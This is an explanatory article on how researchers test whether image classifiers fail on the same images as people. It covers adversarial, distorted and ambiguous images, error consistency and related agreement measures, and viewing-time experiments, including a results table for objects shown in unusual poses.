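# Adversarial, Shifted and Ambiguous Images as Tests of Human-like Visual Classification

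## Why equal accuracy does not mean equal perception

Image classifiers are programs that give a picture one label from a fixed list of categories, such as cat, dog, hat or mug. In the 2010s they began to match people's accuracy on standard collections of photographs. Equal accuracy does not show that a classifier uses the same visual evidence as a person. This matters to vision scientists because they use classifiers as working models of the human visual system, and to engineers because a classifier that relies on different evidence may fail where no person would. People and classifiers label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly, so researchers look for differences using images that cause mistakes or disagreement: distorted photographs, photographs with small calculated changes that mislead a classifier, and pictures that people label in different ways.

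### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. For each category, the simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Stanford (2025) gives an example in its slides for a computer vision course, using a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. The dog score is the highest, at 437.9, so the classifier chooses "dog". Deep neural networks pass the numbers through many layers of such sums, with non-linear steps in between, but they also produce one score per category.

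A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If category $k$ has the score $s_k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A classifier converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three categories into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the category with the largest one. Because the 0.67 comes from this arithmetic, it need not mean that the model is right on two in three such images, let alone that two in three people would give the same answer.

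The weights come from training on images that people have labelled. For each image, the training program computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. According to Duke University's course notes, a good classifier ends with values close to 1 for the recorded category and close to 0 for the others. Because the loss depends only on the probability given to the label, the classifier can learn to use any feature of the picture that raises that probability, whether or not a person would use it.

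Most collections record a single category for each image, called a hard label. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the research on this subject, does so in its standard version of 1,000 categories. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that the people who checked the labels were told to ignore any other object in the picture, even one that belonged to another of these categories. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) re-annotates the validation images, on which most researchers test their models. It reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that 33.3% of the images need more than one label and that 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 categories. A model would therefore have to repeat the errors in the original labels to get a perfect score on them.

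An accuracy score depends on the test images as well as the model. To measure accuracy, researchers hold back part of the labelled collection, usually at random, and count how often the model's answers match the labels. Nobody can test a model on every future picture, so the held-back images serve as a sample, and a sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested models on 10,000 new images gathered from the website that had supplied ImageNet, from a similar period and under the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model on the old test dropped from 83% to 72%. The models' ranking barely changed, and the paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than overfitting to the old test.

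When training and test images share the same regularities, high test accuracy doesn't show which of them a network relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when position was no longer linked to shape, because it had learned where the objects were. A rule based on shape would also have passed the original test, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

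### Equal scores, different failures

Suppose that a person and two classifiers, A and B, label the same 100 photographs and each gets 90 right. The person and A fail on photographs 1 to 10, while B fails on photographs 11 to 20, so on 20 photographs either B or the person is right and the other is wrong. Only A makes the same errors as the person, but accuracy doesn't measure this difference. Two observers with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would share about one failure by chance (10% of 10% of 100 images), and error consistency, the usual measure of such overlap, corrects for chance agreement.

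Checking whether the person and C fail on the same images is still a coarse comparison, because their wrong answers can differ. Both may misclassify a photograph of a cat, she as a tiger and C as an elephant.

Claims of human-level classification have been based on error counts. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported error rates of 5.1% for one practised annotator and 12.0% for another, counting an answer as correct if the recorded label was among five guesses. On a sample of 204 images, GoogLeNet, that year's winning network, had an error rate of 4.9%. In one tally of the human errors, 48.8% occurred because the annotator overlooked the right category in the list of 1,000. A network that computes a score for every category cannot make that mistake, so the similar error rates here came from quite different kinds of mistakes.

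Errors are harder to compare when accuracy is nearly perfect. If A and B each score 99% on 100 images, each makes one error, so whether their errors coincide depends on a single image. Raw agreement does not help. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues) points out that two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never fail on the same one. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) notes that if neither observer makes any errors, error consistency is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

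In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann analysed data in which people and networks both sorted unmodified ImageNet photographs into 16 categories with about 96% accuracy. That left only about four errors per hundred images to compare, so they mostly used outlines, silhouettes and images with conflicting shape and texture, where observers made more mistakes but still did better than guessing. They also caution that similar errors are necessary for the claim that two observers use the same strategy, but do not prove it. Two observers can reach identical answers differently, just as two sorting programs can put every list in the same order by different methods.

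### Three kinds of difficult image

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) image* is unlike those in the training distribution, the range and frequency of images a model learned from. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built such images in *LAION-C*. One of their distortions turns a photograph, such as one of a dog, into a mosaic of small tiles, each a different picture that roughly matches the colour of the area it replaces. The correct answer is still "dog" because the subject hasn't changed. Whether an image is OOD depends on the model. Blur was unfamiliar to networks trained only on ImageNet's clean photographs, but the huge collections that developers now gather from the web contain many blurred images, so Li and colleagues looked for stranger distortions.

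*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) instead defines OOD by human difficulty, as the amount by which a distortion lowers people's accuracy. In 11 of 65 distortion conditions, people did not do reliably better than guessing. The original label is still correct in those conditions, but it is a poor standard for comparing observers because people could not reliably recover it from the image.

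An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image that, unlike random noise, is computed from a model to change that model's answer. For example, an experimenter might move each pixel value in a sharp photograph of a cat up or down by a step or two out of 255, in whichever direction raises the model's score for "dog". A person who compares the two versions will usually see the same cat, but the model's answer may switch to "dog". Experimenters normally keep "cat" as the correct label because they assume the change made no difference to people. That assumption may fail if the perturbation is larger or people see the image only briefly, and the only way to find out is to show people the altered image.

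An *ambiguous image* is one that attentive people label differently because it supports more than one label. For example, one photograph in the ImageNet validation set has the hard label "breakwater". *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) points out that "seashore" is equally correct, yet a model that gives this answer is marked wrong. A better standard for such a picture than any single category is the spread of people's answers, which a soft label records as a set of shares. If 60 people in 100 said "breakwater" and 40 said "seashore", a model that gave "breakwater" a probability of 0.99 would be marked correct, even though that probability is far from the share of people who chose it.

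### Accurate, robust and human-like

A model is *accurate* if its answers match the recorded labels on images from the training distribution. It is *robust* if it stays accurate when images change in ways that don't affect the correct category. A claim of robustness has to specify the kind of change. When Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested networks trained to handle adversarial perturbations, rotating the images by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. A model is *human-like* if it gives the answers people give, including their errors and doubts. Labels are enough to test accuracy and robustness, but testing human-likeness requires answers from people.

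On LAION-C, a set of distorted images, the best vision models classify about as well as the best people or better, but models and people often fail on different images. Li and colleagues compared 58 models with 19 people, who sorted the images into 16 categories in a total of 11,400 laboratory trials. The best model far outscored the best person when stickers, geometric shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark covered the object. The two were about level on mosaics and two other distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest version of one of these, which rebuilds the image from bent vertical lines. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 means failing on exactly the same images. Li and colleagues infer that the models classify images differently from people, probably using background pixels, but they did not establish which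 cues each model used.

The same split appears between two models in the older experiments of Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, who collected answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images and ran 52 models on the same sets. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was far more accurate overall than people, but its error consistency with them was among the lowest in the group. CLIP, trained on 400 million images paired with text, was slightly less accurate than people and had the highest error consistency of any model.

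Some of this difference may follow from the accuracy gap itself. Klein and colleagues show that error consistency cannot be high between two observers whose accuracies are far apart, so a model that makes many fewer errors than people can look unlike them for that reason alone. They also put confidence intervals on the results from those 17 image sets. Many differences between individual models were too small to trust, but the general difference between people and models held up. Noisy Student's low rank is therefore weaker evidence than the broad gap. Still, when a model recognises objects that people miss, its answers differ from theirs, and in that sense very high robustness makes a model less human-like.

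The practical reason to care about the difference is supervision. If a classifier struggles with the same images as its users, they can guess in advance when to distrust it, and familiar kinds of mistakes may be easier to recognise. DT Next's *Vision gap*, an article by visual perception researchers that first appeared in The Conversation, gives the example of a hairless cat, which a system closer to human vision might call a tiger but would be unlikely to call an elephant. The researchers worry more about a self-driving car mistaking a vandalised stop sign for an advertisement, an error few drivers would think to watch for. Xu and colleagues also argue that human-like errors make a model more predictable, but their experiments only compared errors and did not measure whether people foresaw or caught them more easily.

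Human-like errors also have a drawback, because a person who checks a model's answers is likely to miss the mistakes she would have made herself. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann make the related point that combining models helps most when their errors are independent. A radiologist may want a program whose mistakes she can foresee, but she may also want a second reader that makes mistakes on different scans than she does.

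## Measuring whether models and people fail on the same images

A researcher can check whether two observers fail on the same images by showing both the same set and marking each answer right or wrong. The observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong labels differ. Error consistency measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce.

### Deriving error consistency

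Call the observers' accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$, written as shares between 0 and 1. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on a share $p_A p_B$ of the images and both are wrong on a share $(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$. The agreement to expect by chance is the sum of the two:

$$a_{\text{exp}} = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

The researcher then counts the images on which the observers really agreed and divides by the total, which gives the observed agreement $a_{\text{obs}}$. Agreement cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible gain over chance is $1 - a_{\text{exp}}$. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the share of this possible gain that the observers achieved:

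$$\kappa = \frac{a_{\text{obs}} - a_{\text{exp}}}{1 - a_{\text{exp}}}$$

If observers A and B each label 80 of 100 images correctly, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Each makes 20 errors, and κ depends on how many images they both get wrong.

| Shared errors | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
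| 10 | 70 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

With ten shared errors, A alone fails on ten more images and B alone on another ten, which leaves 70 that both get right. They agree on 80 images, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. With no shared errors, κ is −0.25, because they fail together less often than unrelated observers would. This is the lowest possible value in this example, since they are both right on at least 60 images. κ can reach −1 only if both observers are 50% accurate.

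In this example, each additional shared error raises κ by about 0.06. If A and B were both 95% accurate, they would make only five errors each. Each shared error would then raise κ by 0.21, so a single image could move it from −0.05 to 0.16.

Jacob Cohen published the formula in 1960 to measure agreement between people who sort the same material into categories, and social scientists still use it for that. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied it to right and wrong answers from people and image classifiers. The idea of comparing individual answers came from David Green, a hearing researcher who argued in the 1960s that a theory of perception should predict people's responses to individual stimuli as well as their average responses.

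### Networks agree with each other more than with people

For their 2020 comparison, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann reused human answers from two earlier laboratory experiments. In one, ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. They labelled 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, as well as 160 line drawings and 160 black silhouettes. The other experiment provided two people's answers to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

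Sixteen standard convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet labelled the same images. The researchers reduced ImageNet's categories to the 16 broad ones by averaging the probabilities of the categories within each, such as all the dog breeds within "dog". On the images with conflicting shape and texture, they counted an answer as right if it matched the shape.

They also tested CORnet-S, whose developers designed it to resemble the visual areas of the primate brain. Unlike the other networks, it has recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the same layer. At the time, it scored highest on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how well they match brain recordings and behaviour. Its developers called it the best current model of the primate pathway for recognising objects.

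On the images with conflicting shape and texture, the average κ between two people was 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, had an average κ of only 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble a brain, averaged 0.066, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, averaged 0.080. The highest κ between CORnet-S and any person was lower than the lowest κ between any two people. CORnet-S and ResNet-50, however, had a κ of 0.711 with each other, which means they mostly failed on the same images.

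Other pairs of networks agreed about as closely. The highest score, 0.793, came from DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and in how their layers connect. Networks agreed with each other more than people did on the line drawings, the silhouettes and the images with conflicting cues.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were no more consistent with people on the line drawings or the conflicting images, where κ between networks and people stayed near zero. They were more consistent with people on the silhouettes but less consistent on ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, and that the networks use similar strategies whatever their architecture.

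### Unequal accuracies cap the score

The formula corrects for the agreement that two accuracies produce by chance, but the accuracies still limit how high κ can go. On the images with conflicting cues, the average participant was right 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%. At best, all 18 of the network's correct answers in every 100 fall on images that the person also gets right. The two still disagree on the other 60 images that the person gets right. In general, observed agreement cannot exceed

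$$1 - |p_A - p_B|$$

Here observed agreement can be at most 0.40, and chance gives 0.32, so κ cannot rise above about 0.12. The same calculation gives very different limits with the accuracies that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann list for their other images.

| Images | Average person's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting shape and texture | 78% | 18% | about 0.12 |
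| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | about 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | about 0.55 |

ResNet-50's score of 0.068 on the conflicting images therefore looks less bad. It is a fifth of the score between two people, but more than half of the highest score a network with such low accuracy could have reached. On the line drawings, a score near zero was almost inevitable. The limit for pairs of people was much higher. Even the two participants whose accuracies differed most on the conflicting images, at 62% and 86%, could have scored 0.42.

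Accuracy alone still counts against the networks as models of human vision, because people named the shape in 78% of the images and a network named it in only 18%. κ adds little to that evidence. The κ scores between networks are more informative, because CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had the same accuracy, so the formula did not force their errors to coincide or to differ. On the ordinary photographs, people and networks were equally accurate and the researchers still found a large difference in their errors, but the human answers came from only two people, who made few mistakes.

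Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann derived these limits themselves. Klein and colleagues showed in 2025 how much the limits matter in practice, because later studies also computed κ for people and models with vastly different accuracies. Pairs of people tend to have similar accuracies, which favours higher κ. In the extreme case, an observer who makes no errors agrees with any other observer exactly as often as the other is right. That is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0 whether the other observer is right on 30% of the images or 99%.

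### Reading the score as copying

If the accuracies are equal, κ has a simple interpretation. Klein and colleagues imagine that B copies A's result, right or wrong, on a share $c$ of the images and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy as A. The two agree on every copied image, and on the rest they agree as often as chance predicts:

$$a_{\text{obs}} = c + (1-c)\,a_{\text{exp}}$$

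Substituting this into the formula for κ gives κ = $c$. In the earlier example, B would therefore score 0.375 if it copied A on 37.5% of the images and classified the rest independently. Nobody supposes that networks really copy people, but the comparison makes κ easier to interpret.

If the accuracies differ, κ equals the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies and on which observer does the copying. For example, if a person is right on 80% of the images and a model on 60%, a κ of 0.36 could mean that the model copied half of the person's results or that the person copied a third of the model's.

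The factor disappears if the copied observer is right exactly half of the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend images that people classify with 50% accuracy, so that κ equals the copying probability whatever the model's accuracy. Unequal accuracies still limit how much a model can copy, though. A model that is right on 90% of such images cannot have copied more than a fifth of the person's results, because copying more would have given it an error rate above 10%.

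### People also disagree with each other

Two people do not fail on exactly the same images, so the usual standard for a model's agreement with a person is the human-human ceiling, the κ between two people on the same images, rather than a κ of 1. Researchers often divide a model's score by this ceiling. With a human-human score of 0.331, ResNet-50's 0.068 becomes 0.21.

Dividing a model's score by the human-human score makes it easier to compare images of different difficulty, but it doesn't remove the effect of unequal accuracies. ResNet-50 could not have scored above about 0.12 on the conflicting images, so it could have reached at most 36% of the ceiling. Division also works badly when people hardly agree among themselves. If the human-human score were 0.02, a chance difference of 0.01 in the model's score would equal half the ceiling.

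Some of the disagreement between people is noise. Most networks give the same answer every time they receive the same image, but a person may answer differently on a second viewing because her attention wandered or her eyes and brain registered the picture slightly differently. *Decision-margin consistency*, which proposes another measure of agreement, warns that ignoring this noise makes two observers look less similar than they are.

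For the same reason, the human-human ceiling is not a strict upper limit. Suppose that people share a common pattern of right and wrong results, and that each person departs from it at random on 10% of the images. Two people then agree on 82% of the images, made up of the 81% where neither departs from the pattern and the 1% where both do. A model that always followed the common pattern would agree with each of them on 90%. A model could therefore exceed the ceiling by following the pattern more consistently than a typical person does. Human noise cannot explain why a model scores well below the ceiling, because scores between two people include noise from both, while scores between a model and a person include human noise from only one.

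### How many images a comparison needs

κ also depends on which images happened to be in the test. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann simulated unrelated observers to see which scores could arise by chance, which tells a researcher whether a result differs from zero. It doesn't tell her how precisely she has measured a score of, say, 0.3, or whether it differs from another model's 0.25.

Klein and colleagues answered those questions with a bootstrap. A program takes two observers' results on 400 images and draws an image at random 400 times, putting it back each time, so some images come up more than once and others not at all. It computes κ for the new set and repeats the procedure many times. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the κ scores.

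To see how wide such intervals are, they simulated pairs of observers with a true κ of 0.5. With 400 images, the interval spanned about 0.2, roughly the difference between people and models on the distorted-image benchmark of Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues. The intervals were wider for observers who were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With few images, κ for these observers was also too low on average, because one observer sometimes made no errors in a redrawn set, which made κ 0.

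Klein and colleagues then returned to that benchmark and its 52 models. Each combination of distortion and strength contains 160 to 640 images, usually with answers from four to six people. The benchmark averages κ over the people, then over the strengths of each distortion, then over the 17 kinds of image. They repeated this calculation 10,000 times with resampled results. The gap between people and models remained, but each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

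To measure how stable the ranking was as a whole, they used Kendall's τ (tau). For every pair of models, it records whether two rankings put them in the same order (a concordant pair) or in opposite orders (a discordant pair). τ is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones. The average τ between the original ranking and the redrawn ones was 0.88. In their July 2025 preprint, Klein and colleagues take this to mean that a pair has an 88% chance of being concordant, but that is a slip. If there are no ties, the two shares add up to 1, so the concordant share is

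$$\frac{1 + 0.88}{2} = 0.94$$

The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, about 80 of which would change order in a typical redraw. The overall ranking is therefore quite stable, though a model's exact place in it is not.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is also a cautious way to test whether the models differ. All the models labelled the same images and were compared with the same people, so part of the measurement error is shared and would cancel if a researcher bootstrapped the difference between two models directly. This might reveal differences between some models whose intervals overlap.

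The results for Brain-Score are less direct because it had not kept the models' answers to individual images. Part of its behavioural ranking uses the human answers from the same benchmark and divides each score by the human-human ceiling. Klein and colleagues undid this division for the 30 models most consistent with people. They then simulated each model's answers with their copying model, assuming an accuracy in the middle of the range that its score allowed. A vision transformer (ViT) trained with CLIP's method again came first, but the intervals for the others were so wide that any of the top ten could have been second. The true intervals may be somewhat wider or narrower because the accuracies were assumed, but small differences in this ranking are clearly weak grounds for calling one network more human-like than another.

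The gap between people and models is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of test images. Its size is harder to interpret, because a confidence interval does not correct for differences in accuracy. Klein and colleagues considered leaving out the distortions on which a model's accuracy was far from that of people, but each model would then have been tested on a different set of distortions, and the scores would not have been comparable.

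For new experiments they recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, an accuracy of about 75% and never more than 90%, and a confidence interval with every score. An accuracy of 75% leaves enough errors to compare without discouraging the participants, though the score then loses the exact interpretation in terms of copying that it would have at 50%. Since the width of an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, 1,000 trials would reduce the span of 0.2 to about 0.13. That is enough to detect the large differences between people and many networks, but not a difference of 0.05 between two networks unless the researcher averages over many such tests. In the 2020 experiment, people met the recommendations for trials and accuracy on the images with conflicting cues, with 1,280 trials and an accuracy of 78%, but the networks' accuracy was too low,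 at around 18%.

### Comparing the wrong answers

Error consistency ignores which wrong label an observer chose. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) uses a multiple-choice exam to show why that choice matters. Two students who fail the same questions may have failed them because those questions were the hardest. If they also tick the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be misleading. The paper proposes two measures that take the chosen wrong labels into account.

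Misclassification agreement applies Cohen's formula to the labels two observers gave, using only the images that both got wrong. The observed agreement is the share of these images on which both chose the same wrong label, and the chance agreement is calculated from how often each observer used each label.

Suppose a person and two models all fail on the same 20 photographs of bears and get everything else right. Both models then have an error consistency of 1 with the person. The person calls ten of the bears "dog" and the other ten "cat". The first model also uses each label ten times and matches the person on 16 of the 20 photographs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so misclassification agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. The second model calls every bear "book", which gives a misclassification agreement of 0. Because only identical labels count, a model that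 called every bear "wolf" would also get 0, although most people would find that mistake far more natural.

The other measure, class-level error divergence, does not require shared errors at all. Suppose that the person fails on ten bears and calls eight of them "dog" and two "cat", while a model fails on ten different bears and also calls eight "dog" and two "cat". Error consistency is negative, and there are no shared errors from which to compute misclassification agreement. Yet both observers confuse bears with the same animals in the same proportions. Class-level error divergence picks up this similarity by comparing the shares of wrong labels within each true category:

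$$D = \sum_i w_i \, \mathrm{JSD}(P_i, Q_i)$$

$P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the two observers' shares of wrong labels for category $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is larger for categories with more errors. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far two sets of shares lie from their average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no label in common. The person and the model in the example have a divergence of 0. If the model had called two of its bears "dog" and eight "cat", the divergence would be 0.28. If it had called all ten "book", the divergence would be 1. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues add half a count to every possible label before computing the shares, which makes the results less extreme when there are few errors.

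This measure does not require observers to have seen the same images, so it also works with old studies that published only a table of how often people confused each category with each other one. However, it pools all the images in a category, so two observers could have the same confusions overall and still disagree about every image. It therefore cannot replace a comparison of the answers that many people give to one ambiguous image.

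The measures also diverge in real data. On 14 sets of distorted images, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found many pairs of observers who failed on the same images but chose different wrong labels, which gave them high error consistency and low misclassification agreement. This happened mostly on heavily distorted images, where both observers had low accuracy. Other pairs, mostly with high accuracy, had the opposite pattern. High accuracy makes misclassification agreement unreliable because it leaves few shared errors to compare. Two unrelated observers who are each 95% accurate would both be wrong on only two or three images in 1,000. Overall, some pairs of models were the most alike, followed by pairs of people, then pairs of a person and a model.

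Similar errors may not come from similar processing. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found that networks with similar errors, by their measures, also tended to have similar internal activity. They had no brain recordings to make the same comparison with people, so they showed this link only between networks.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues later combined error consistency and misclassification agreement into one average for each of 31 models and divided it by the average for pairs of people. They concluded that no model came close to the level of agreement between people. On mildly distorted images, however, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, even though their error consistency with people was lower than that between people. These models often failed on different images from people, but when a model and a person both failed on an image, they chose the same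 wrong label almost as often as two people did.

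## How viewing time and answer options change the comparison

Error consistency and misclassification agreement are both calculated from answers that depend on how the experimenter ran the test. A person who sees a photograph for a fifth of a second and has to pick one of 16 categories makes mistakes she would not make with more time or a free choice of words. A standard classifier has no time limit, but it has to pick one of the categories it learned and cannot answer "I don't know". These conditions cause some of the differences and some of the similarities between people and models.

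### One trial from fixation to answer

In the laboratory experiments of *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), participants sat in a dark room with their chin on a rest, 123 cm from a screen. Each trial began with a small square, shown for 300 milliseconds to draw their gaze to the centre of the screen. A photograph about 6 cm wide then appeared there for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask (a patch of random visual noise) for another 200 milliseconds. Finally, 16 icons appeared for 1,500 milliseconds, one for each category, and participants clicked on the one that fit best. They could change their answer, as only the last click counted. Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds, so 1,280 trials took 47 minutes without breaks.

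The experimenters told participants to guess when unsure and marked trials with no click, about 2% of the total, as wrong.

The networks in this experiment had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the researchers had to convert 1,000 probabilities into one of the same 16 answers. For each answer, they added up the probabilities of the ImageNet categories that belonged to it, and they took the answer with the largest total as the network's choice. They ignored ImageNet categories that belonged to none of the 16.

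Suppose a network gives "lampshade" a probability of 0.50, each of 100 dog breeds 0.003 and each of four kinds of bear 0.05. Adding the probabilities within each category gives 0.30 for dog and 0.20 for bear, so the researchers record "dog", although "lampshade" had the highest single probability. In their 2020 comparison, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann averaged the probabilities instead of adding them. The averages here are 0.003 for dog and 0.05 for bear, so the same output would count as "bear".

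Adding the probabilities favours broad categories with many members, so a network that gave all 1,000 specific categories the same probability would always answer "dog" if dogs had the most members. Averaging removes that advantage but can override a confident answer. If the network gave "beagle" 0.90 and each kind of bear 0.01, the average would be 0.009 for dog and 0.01 for bear, so the recorded answer would be "bear".

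### Brief views, forced choices and short lists

The brief view is meant to make the comparison fairer to the networks. A standard network passes an image through its layers once. The brain also has many recurrent connections, which send signals back to earlier stages, and a person who keeps looking can reprocess the picture and move her eyes to another part of it. A view of 200 milliseconds allows only one glance, and the mask interrupts processing that would otherwise continue after the picture has gone. Some repeated processing still occurs. According to research reviewed by Ollikka and colleagues in their study of unusual poses, signals travel mainly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds, after which recurrent processing begins within the visual system.

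The forced choice hides how often people had no idea. Suppose that a participant recognises a share $r$ of the images and guesses at random on the rest, with a probability $g$ of guessing correctly. Her accuracy is then

$$p = r + (1-r)\,g$$

A participant who recognises half of the images and guesses on the rest scores 53% on average with 16 options and 75% with two. A researcher can reverse the formula to estimate $r$ as $(p-g)/(1-g)$, which puts scores from tests with different numbers of options on one scale, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. This corrects the average but cannot show which answers were guesses, because the same response is recorded whether a participant is sure that she saw a dog or clicks on the dog at random.

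A short list also helps people who saw very little. A participant who made out only a long pale shape against blue may choose "airplane" because the other 15 categories fit even less well. Without the list, she might have said "a bird" or "no idea". For the same reason, researchers disagree about what it means when people given a few options pick a model's label for a nonsense image.

### Performance and competence

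Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does in a particular situation. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to image classifiers. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form and has just slipped. Babies evidently expect objects to fall, because they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. When they drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, clumsy hands may be the reason.

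A difference can also remain when the test is made fairer. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers never learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes a missing mental ability a more likely explanation than the vocal tract.

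Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and models fairer. The first is to give the model human limits, for example by passing its images through a simulated retina. In one experiment, this produced perturbations that also misled people who saw the images briefly. The second is to constrain people as models are constrained, by showing them images briefly or having them choose from a fixed list of labels. The third is to give people and models different versions of the task, each suited to the one doing it.

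An experiment with cropped photographs shows why a task may need two versions, one with images chosen by testing people and one with images chosen by testing a network. People could recognise an airplane from a crop that showed its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy fell sharply when the crop was made slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same crops declined gradually, which suggested that they recognise objects by a different process. But the experimenters had found these crops by testing people. When other researchers used a network to find the crops, the network's accuracy fell as sharply as people's had, although people and networks still needed different parts of the picture.

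Firestone thinks one of the networks' failures does reflect a missing ability. Nine CNNs learned to judge whether one abstract shape enclosed another, but did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. People find this second task easy, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Other researchers had taken this kind of failure as evidence that a network needs feedback connections. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue from their own case study of visual reasoning that feedback may not be necessary. The failure shows what these nine networks learned, but it doesn't establish a limit on all networks without feedback.

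The distinction applies to both people and models. People who fail after a glimpse may still be able to recognise the object, and a model that answers in the wrong format may have identified it. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score on Brain-Score despite having a human brain. Researchers could also use the distinction to excuse any failure, so those who blame the test conditions should change them and see whether the failure disappears.

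### Objects in unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025) varied viewing time in *A Comparison Between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses*. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects, such as a cannon, a canoe and a crib, upright and in 180 random orientations, without a background. Noisy Student, the network trained on 300 million images, labelled all the pictures. For each object, they picked an unusual pose that Noisy Student recognised and, where possible, one that it got wrong. This gave them 51 upright and 96 rotated pictures.

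Each trial offered two labels, the correct one and a wrong one that Noisy Student had ranked highly. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed each picture. All 24 people then saw the same pictures again for as long as they liked, taking two seconds on average. The researchers also tested five image classification networks other than Noisy Student and seven vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text.

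| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
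| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

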